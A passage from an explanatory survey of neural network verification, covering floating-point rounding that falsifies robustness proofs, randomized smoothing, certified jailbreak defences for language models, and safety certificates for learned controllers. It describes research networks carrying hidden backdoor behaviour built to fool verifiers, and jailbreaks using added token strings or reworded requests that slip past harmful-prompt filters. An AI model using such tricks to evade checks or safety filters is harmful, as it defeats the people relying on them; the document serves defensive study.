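| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row contains the same three numbers in a different order. Single precision now gives the right answer because the computer never has to store 2²⁴ + 1. Shorter formats, which AI chips use to save time and memory, make the same kind of error with much smaller numbers. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, rounds 256 + 1 to 256.

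Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), an activation function in some networks, never decreases as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it sometimes decreases in single precision. For example, its value is 0.9375 when x is 15, but 0.93749994 when x is about three millionths larger.

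Rounding affects both the running network and the verifier's own calculations. Most verifiers ignore at least one of these effects, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among several tools that assume exact arithmetic for both.

### Why the order of additions changes

A neuron with a thousand inputs adds up a thousand products. A graphics processor usually splits a sum like this into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the subtotals. The best way to split it depends on the chip. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, squared and added up 10,000 copies of 0.01, which should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905.

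The batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together, can also change the grouping. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which batch size, precision, and the number and type of graphics processors all changed a language model's answers, even though the model always picked its highest-scoring word. Software also makes a difference, and *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) lists several causes, including faster approximate arithmetic and programs that simplify a formula before running it.

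These differences are usually tiny, but they can change an answer when two options have nearly equal scores. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports asking the same model, on three systems, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The scores differed on all three, and on one the model's predicted word changed.

Even a single machine can be inconsistent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that, given the same input 10,000 times, produced three different outputs on AMD hardware but only one on Nvidia hardware. Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model corresponds to a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. A verifier normally proves properties of only the exact function, which no computer runs.

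### False proofs of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding could make a complete verifier's robustness claims false. They tested MIPVerify, which translates a network into a problem for a mixed-integer solver. They trained one small network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then ran each with five routines for convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers.

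Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Images like this exist for any network of the usual kind. Let g(x) be the smallest margin in the allowed region around an image x. It is positive if the network classifies x robustly and negative if the network gives x another label. Because g is continuous, between an image of the first kind and one of the second there is an image where g is positive but as close to zero as one likes. A complete verifier has to call that image robust, yet a tiny rounding error could change its label.

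Jia and Rinard then searched near each darkened image for another image that the running code classified differently. They tested 32 images from each collection with five routines, making 320 cases, and found a false robustness claim in 82 of them. Every routine failed on at least one image from each collection. Winograd convolution, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

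CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left some room for error. Jia and Rinard could still design a network that made it give a false answer.

Jia and Rinard reject allowing for rounding error by proving robustness up to a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. The error could exceed the difference, because it depends on the network, and whoever chooses the weights can make it larger.

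*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits rounding error inside a verifier, MIPVerify. The test network and MIPVerify both used double precision, but the solver behind MIPVerify did not necessarily add numbers in the same order as the network, so their rounding could differ. The researchers added hidden behaviour to an ordinary digit classifier, which a small change to the image would trigger. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images could be altered to cause an error, the same figure as for the original classifier, when the true figure was 100%.

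Zombori and colleagues also proposed a simple defence: changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and its verification results unchanged. In the altered network, the change disabled the hidden behaviour about half the time. In a case where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence, and thought that a reliable verifier would have to model every detail of how the network runs.

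### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025, Szász and colleagues distinguished two meanings of soundness that earlier work had often confused. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, including any variation between runs.

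Verifiers that use interval bounds can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding outwards (each lower bound down and each upper bound up). Szász and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness. For example, a deployed network that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision can get 0. The exact answer is 1, so a theoretically sound interval has to contain 1 but may leave out the 0 that the network calculates.

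- A verifier that uses double precision gets the interval from 1 to 1. This contains the exact answer but not the network's.
- A verifier that uses single precision but calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 also gets the interval from 1 to 1.
- A verifier that uses single precision and the network's own order first gets an interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, then one from 0 to 2. This contains both answers.

The third verifier succeeds because it copies every step of the network and rounds outwards. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's result stays inside the interval.

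Copying the steps is not enough for methods that carry straight lines through the network. The proof of y ≤ 3 in the previous section relied on the x2 terms cancelling exactly, which they do in algebra but may not on a computer. For example, such a method would simplify (x + 1) − x to 1, while a single-precision network gets 0 when x is 2²⁴.

If the order of the additions can vary, a practically sound verifier has to allow for every order that might occur. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as the same. Real hardware uses only some of them, but a neuron may have thousands of inputs, so the number of possible orders can still be very large.

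Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on an MNIST classifier with four kinds of modification, which made its behaviour depend on the precision or order of its arithmetic. All ten set-ups missed the precision-dependent modification and the hardest of the order-dependent ones. The modified classifier's accuracy could be 98.11% in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits right, so an accuracy of 0.11% reflects deliberate misclassification rather than ordinary numerical noise.

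The annual verifier competition has had to decide which version of a network its verdicts apply to. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it broke the problem's rules slightly, so, as Ladner and colleagues point out, "holds" and "violated" could both be correct answers to the same problem. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the rules exactly, and the organisers calculated the output with one fixed version of a standard program. This makes the results repeatable, but a different program could still give a different verdict in a borderline case.

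### How often rounding matters without an adversary

None of these results shows how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Zombori and Szász and their colleagues built networks to mislead verifiers, and Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. Möller and colleagues, who also built misleading networks, say that hardware differences rarely change a prediction by themselves. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the similar point that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless if the leading answer is far enough ahead.

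Murray measured the problem more directly, using a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. If the input moves by a straight-line (Euclidean) distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. So if the margin at x is greater than L × ε, no input within ε of x can have a different label.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) presented the certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved the code sound. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network makes none either.

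Murray looked for false certificates on three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing pictures). False certificates were easy to find at tiny distances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each network. At the distances the networks were meant to withstand, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for any of the test images, though it could have missed some.

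The result changed when Murray altered the networks to make their rounding errors larger. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the usual distance. At least 24 of these certificates were false, as were at least 204 for Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates). The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from ordinary ones because its check does not depend on the size of the rounding errors.

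Rounding is therefore probably a small risk for someone who trains a similar network and runs it in single precision, but a larger one for someone verifying a stranger's network. Lower precision also makes accidental false certificates more likely. When Murray ran the ordinary networks in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at distances of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision.

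### Repairs and their costs

One way to account for rounding errors is to fix the precision and order of every operation and verify exactly that calculation. Zombori and colleagues note that the proof then holds for only one implementation. The network's owner may have to give up faster routines, and needs a new analysis after changing to a chip or library that calculates differently.

The verifier also needs a full description of the calculation. Standard file formats for networks leave out many of the details, so Manino and colleagues wrote networks and parts of networks as C programs, which make them explicit. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 verification tasks with known answers. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time,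 and the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by making every number a whole multiple of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on ordinary hardware. If every input to a layer is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, then each product is a multiple of s × t, and so is their exact sum. As long as the hardware's total error is always less than half of s × t, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s × t gives the exact answer, whatever the order of the additions.

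A chip must finish the sum before rounding, or the order of addition can change the result. If it rounded to whole numbers after every addition, 100.4 + (0.4 + 0.5) would give 101 and (100.4 + 0.4) + 0.5 would give 102. Networks that use such coarse numbers also need their own training and verification methods, which researchers had studied much less when Jia and Rinard were writing.

Verifying the certifier itself removes a different set of errors. Tobler and colleagues found two programming mistakes and one rounding flaw in an earlier, unverified certifier. One of the programming mistakes made the Lipschitz constants far too small for certain networks. On one such network, 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified as robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images certified as robust. Their own certifier rules out all three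 flaws, but it uses exact arithmetic, which is slow. Calculating the bound for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours.

Murray's 2026 certifier is much faster and also allows for rounding in the network. A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can put the outputs for two extremely close inputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the network in exact arithmetic and adds two error terms. Let m be the computed margin at x.

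1. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ bounds the rounding error at x.
2. The exact margin at any input within ε of x is at least m − E₁ − Lε.
3. The margin that the computer calculates at that input is at least m − E₁ − Lε − E₂, where E₂ bounds the rounding error anywhere in the region.

If the last quantity is positive, the label can't change. The error bounds hold for any order of addition, so the certifier doesn't depend on the order the hardware uses. The certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances.

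The stricter check also rejects some inputs that are robust. Murray recovered some of these by running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring the actual size of its numbers and errors. The table shows the share of test inputs the certifier approved for networks running in single precision.

| Data set | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
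|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 types of character) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 types of character) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 was large because its images contain more numbers and their overall magnitude was much larger relative to the change being certified, which made the bound on rounding errors larger. The size of the network was not the cause, since the network for EMNIST-ByClass had the same design and lost only 1.16 percentage points. The stricter check caused no loss on any of the six data sets in double precision, but it approved no inputs in 16-bit precision.

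Other verifiers that account for rounding can verify far fewer inputs. In single-precision mode, ERAN, an older tool, verified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of the five image networks. Murray's certifier took between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a preparatory calculation that took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. The theory assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately and in the standard way, so it doesn't yet cover chips that combine several operations into one, or the specialised arithmetic of many AI accelerators. For the experiments, Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor and avoided TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero.

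## Robustness certificates from random sampling

The verifiers in the previous two sections follow a network's arithmetic step by step, so they slow down as networks grow and need new mathematics for each new type of component. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by running the network on many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. A short formula then gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer.

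### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that most later work uses. Take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and an image x. Add to every number in x some random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a noisy copy. If pA is the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance R of x, where

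R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and the other 1% "speed limit". If an attacker moves the image a little, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. We know that "speed limit" covers 1% of the old cloud, but not which part. In the worst case, it covers everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move, because the move raises the probability of those points by the largest factor. To cut off exactly 1% of the cloud, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations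 from x, which is a distance of 1.16. Moving the image by 1.16 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and ties the vote, so "stop sign" still wins after any shorter move.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since f might have this flat boundary. The true radius for a particular network may be larger.

The proof uses only how often f gives each label, so the network can be of any size or design, and no one has to split its neurons into cases. Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the proof, because f can be the code that runs, but rounding in the noise could still break the proof's assumptions.

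In exchange, the guarantee covers only g. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations, since some uses, such as physical simulation, need the output of the original model, f. A company that certified g and then deployed f to save time would have no guarantee.

### What a finite sample can prove

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

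1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, use it as pA, take pB to be 1 minus the bound, and return R. Otherwise, abstain.

An unlucky sample can therefore produce a false certificate. The chance is at most 0.1% per image, so someone who certified 10,000 images could expect up to ten false certificates and would not know which ones they were.

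The number of copies also limits the certified radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed about 1.9. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite.

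| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Finding g's label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to decide for 12% of the images. An attacker could force the system to abstain by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

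### Results on large image classifiers

When Cohen and colleagues were writing, exact verifiers could handle networks with at most about 100,000 neurons, and smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly with at least the stated radius. The later figures are from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

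| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

Much of the improvement came from removing the noise after adding it. The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. In one of them, a classifier trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy of 69.8%, while one trained only on clean images had 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

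*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided special training by putting a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. This method certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues noticed that the denoised image can differ a lot from the original, and trained the classifier on some of the worst cases. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their result of 74% could be off by about nine percentage points.

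Some networks of this size now have certificates that don't depend on sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one and two billion parameters in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, as Murray's does, so a single run of the network gives a radius with no chance of sampling error. The larger network certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, well below the 64% for smoothing, and labelled only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. The method works only for networks designed around the proof, whereas smoothing also works on existing classifiers.

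### Noise, accuracy and the number of inputs

For given values of pA and pB, doubling σ doubles the radius, but stronger noise hides more of the picture. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Removing the noise reduces this loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues tested Carlini's method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), using a classifier that is normally 88.6% accurate. After smoothing, its accuracy was 69.6% at σ = 1 and 46.8% at σ = 2.

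Strong noise can make a label disappear, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows with simple shapes. Suppose f gives a label only to images within a distance of 1 from a central image. Noise moves an image of d numbers by about σ√d, so once σ exceeds 1/√d, most noisy copies of even the central image fall outside that region, and g never returns the label. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this would happen once σ exceeds about 0.0026. Smoothing works on many images at σ = 1, so real labels must cover much more spread-out regions.

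The number of inputs also matters if the attacker can change every pixel slightly, as most of the verifiers in the earlier sections allow. Changing each of d numbers by ε moves the image a distance of ε√d, so a radius of R covers a change of only R/√d to every number at once. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so a radius of 1 covers a change of 1/388 to each colour value, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Covering eight steps would take a radius of about 12.

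Other kinds of noise do no better if the noise on each number is independent and comes from the same symmetric distribution. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the certifiable change per pixel then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the numbers. Raising each number by ε raises the sum by εd, but the random noise partly cancels out, so its standard deviation in the sum is only σ√d. An ε of roughly σ/√d is therefore enough to change the label. With uniform noise over a fixed range, the certifiable change shrinks even faster, as 1/d. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that choosing a different σ for each input also has problems in high dimensions.

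These results hold σ fixed, but larger pictures can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide gives one 56 pixels wide with a quarter of the noise. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times the σ. Its √d is also four times as large, so the certifiable change per pixel stays the same. Averaging doesn't help when the extra numbers carry separate information.

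*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound on the Euclidean radius that contains 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. This doesn't follow for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, because the bound multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d. The product is about 5σ for any d.

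### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Researchers have recently tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires, partly because people want to smooth much larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that handle both pictures and text. It describes tens of thousands of runs per input as impractical for these models and derives how the radius depends on the number of samples. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network and is nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing.

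Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs pass the test after an attacker has changed their label. On ImageNet, at a small radius of 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of images with one run each, while full smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs each. Using full smoothing only on images that failed the quick test raised the share to 72% and averaged 779 runs per image. All three methods needed another 50 runs per image to choose the label.

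This guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, where the 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, whatever the image shows. The 5% is an average over all inputs, so if night-time photographs made up 4% of them, the quick test could wrongly approve every one and still stay within the 5% limit. The sample used to set the threshold also has to resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

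### Small distances and unchanged meaning

A certificate covers changes that are small under a chosen measure of distance, but people want a system to handle changes that leave the meaning the same. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes smoothing's guarantees as covering additive changes, in which an attacker adds numbers to the input. Brightening an ImageNet picture by 5% of the full range is an additive change, but it moves the picture a distance of about 19, far beyond any radius in the table above.

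Some changes to an image are small in distance but alter its meaning, which creates a specification gap. A one-pixel decimal point, printed in black on a white label, changes three colour values from 1 to 0, a distance of about 1.7. If a classifier that reads doses from photographs of medicine labels had a certified radius of 2, it would have to give the same reading with and without the decimal point.

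### Certificates for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small distance, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise isn't well defined for words. Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense to the request, and it doesn't matter if a person would notice it.

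Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a method called erase-and-check that works without noise. It uses a filter, a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against an added ending of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), it does the following:

1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
2. Erase the last token and check what is left, repeating this until 20 tokens are gone.
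3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check rejects the attacked version, whatever the added tokens are.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that nobody has disguised. The language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test. Without the erasing, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

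A filter that flagged everything would have a perfect certificate, so a filter's errors on safe prompts matter too. Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, erase-and-check still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert tokens anywhere, because covering those insertions requires many more checks.

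The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker can add tokens, as the table shows for a 50-token prompt with up to six added tokens.

| Where the added tokens can be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 286 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 18 million |

In the tests with DistilBERT, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. For added endings, checking a random 30% of the versions took less than 0.03 seconds and caught over 90% of the attacks, but it provides no certificate.

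The certificate doesn't cover a request that the attacker has reworded, translated or hidden inside a long story, because erasing a few tokens from such a prompt doesn't recover anything the filter is known to flag. DistilBERT's perfect score is also weak evidence about differently worded requests, because its training and test requests came from the same collection.

SmoothLLM, another defence against jailbreaks, is closer to randomised smoothing. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N copies independently has a probability p of defeating the attack, the probability that at least half of them do is

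Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and p = 0.8, the defence works 98.8% of the time. With p = 0.4, it works only 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

The guarantee depends on p, which the proof calculates by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more characters of the added string have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of two known types of attack fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper assumes instead that an attack fails with at least a certain probability, and estimates the numbers from data on those attacks. This is more realistic, but an attacker could design a new string to survive random changes, and the existing data would be little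 help in predicting its success rate. Erase-and-check needs no such assumption about the added tokens.

*Provable Defense Framework* randomly deletes parts of the prompt instead. As a simplified example of how this can give a certificate, suppose an attacker replaces five words in a 100-word request, and the defender takes a majority vote of the model's responses to many random selections of ten words. About 58% of the selections contain none of the attacker's words, so the attack can affect at most 42% of the votes. If the model would have refused at least 93% of the selections from the original request, most votes are certain to still be for refusal. But the model then has to recognise a dangerous request from ten of its words, and many such fragments would look harmless.

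## Learned controllers with proofs of safe operation

The proofs in the last three sections concern one answer to one input. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. To prove that a robot or an aircraft operates safely, a researcher has to rule out every harmful sequence of events, however long.

### Invariant sets

Suppose a warehouse robot follows a line on the floor, with shelves one metre away on either side. Let x be its distance to the right of the line in metres (negative on the left). Every second, the controller steers the robot back by a tenth of that distance, and bumps in the floor push it sideways by w. Its position one second later is

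x′ = 0.9x + w

The robot is safe as long as |x| ≤ 1. The system model assumes that |w| is never more than 0.05.

If |x| ≤ 0.5, then |x′| ≤ 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. A robot within half a metre of the line is therefore still within half a metre a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that. The states within half a metre of the line form an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can't leave. This set lies between the shelves, so a robot that starts in it never hits them.

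Invariance reduces a claim about all future steps to a claim about one step, which the verifiers in the earlier sections can check. If a neural network chose the steering correction u(x), a verifier would only have to prove that |x − u(x)| ≤ 0.45 whenever |x| ≤ 0.5.

Now suppose the floor slopes, which pushes the robot 0.2 to the right every second. If the robot starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.65, 0.785, 0.907 and then 1.016, so it hits the shelf in the fourth second. Without the shelves, it would drift towards x = 2, where the controller's correction equals the push. The proof is still correct, but it covers only pushes of at most 0.05.

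A false assumption doesn't always cause harm. With pushes of up to 0.1, the whole range |x| ≤ 1 is invariant, so the robot would stay safe on a floor twice as rough as the model assumes. A designer can calculate this margin but has to measure the floor to know whether it is enough.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

An invariant set is hard to describe directly when a system has many variables, so researchers look for a function that marks its edge. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η, and in the simplest case require that:

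- B is at most γ at every starting state
- B is at least η at every unsafe state
- if B is at most δ now, it is at most δ one step later, whatever the allowed disturbance

For a robot that starts within 0.3 metres of the line, B(x) = |x| works with γ = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and η = 1. B starts below δ and can never rise above it, so the robot never reaches a state where B is 1.

Every safe system has a barrier certificate, such as the function that equals 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. But working out which states the system can reach is the original problem, so the hard part is finding a certificate that someone can write down and check.

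A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point. The function is lowest at that point and falls along every path towards it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy. For the robot on a perfectly smooth floor, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.81. On the bumpy floor, V can rise near the line, but it falls whenever |x| is more than 0.5, so a robot knocked off course moves back towards the invariant set.

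### Training a network to be the certificate

Engineers have usually designed Lyapunov functions by hand, using the physics of the system. Abate describes an automatic method that trains a neural network to be the certificate:

1. A learner trains the network to satisfy the conditions at a sample of states.
2. A verifier, usually an SMT solver, searches all states for one that breaks a condition.
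3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

For the robot, the learner might propose B(x) = |x| with δ = 0.4. The verifier finds a counterexample at x = 0.4 and w = 0.05, because the next position is 0.41. The learner raises δ to 0.5, and the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

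The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the verifier rejects a bad certificate. But the verifier needs the system's equations, and it has the same trouble with large networks as the verifiers described earlier. The loop may also run forever without finding a certificate.

Two recent papers reduce the computation needed for the check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that a ReLU network meets exactly when it is a valid barrier certificate, so one algorithm can prove a candidate valid or invalid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training the network on whole regions of states, using bounds similar to those in interval bound propagation. A training error of zero then proves that the certificate is valid.

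### Systems with thousands of variables

Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In some traffic models, for example, extra cars on one stretch of road never reduce the number on another. The method also requires that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe.

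If B is also monotone, the states can be divided into boxes, and checking two corners of a box covers all of the infinitely many states in it. Let a be the corner where every variable is lowest and b the corner where every variable is highest. It is enough to check that if B(a) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ one step after b, with the disturbance at its highest. If any state in the box has B ≤ δ, then so does a, because B is lowest there. The successor of that state is no higher than the successor of b, so B is at most δ there as well.

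The method developed by Alavi and colleagues certified a population model with 100 variables in 10 seconds. Neither of the two earlier methods they tested could certify the model with three variables within 12 hours. Their method also certified a road network with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes, and a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, laid out like a power grid, in 13 minutes. The number of simulator runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of variables, provided larger systems don't need more boxes.

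The method has no access to the system's equations, so it has to assume that the system is monotone. Alavi and colleagues say that knowledge of the physics often justifies this assumption, but a single interaction that violates it would invalidate the proof. All of these benchmarks were also simulations, so the certificates describe the simulators and may not hold for physical systems. Kwiatkowska (2025) says in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* that the use of certification is lagging behind as models become more complex.

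### Random disturbances

If large disturbances are possible but rare, a proof can only put an upper limit on the probability of harm. Abate describes certificates based on supermartingales, which are quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value. If such a quantity is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

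Suppose each push moves the robot 0.2 metres and is equally likely to be to the left or right. The expected value of x² after one second is 0.81x² + 0.04, so it rises by at most 0.04 per second. A similar argument shows that a robot starting on the line has at most a 0.04N chance of hitting a shelf within N seconds. For five seconds the bound is 20%, although the robot can't reach a shelf in that time, since five pushes in the same direction would move it only 0.82 metres. No useful bound exists for unlimited time, because the robot will eventually be pushed in one direction enough times in a row to hit a shelf.

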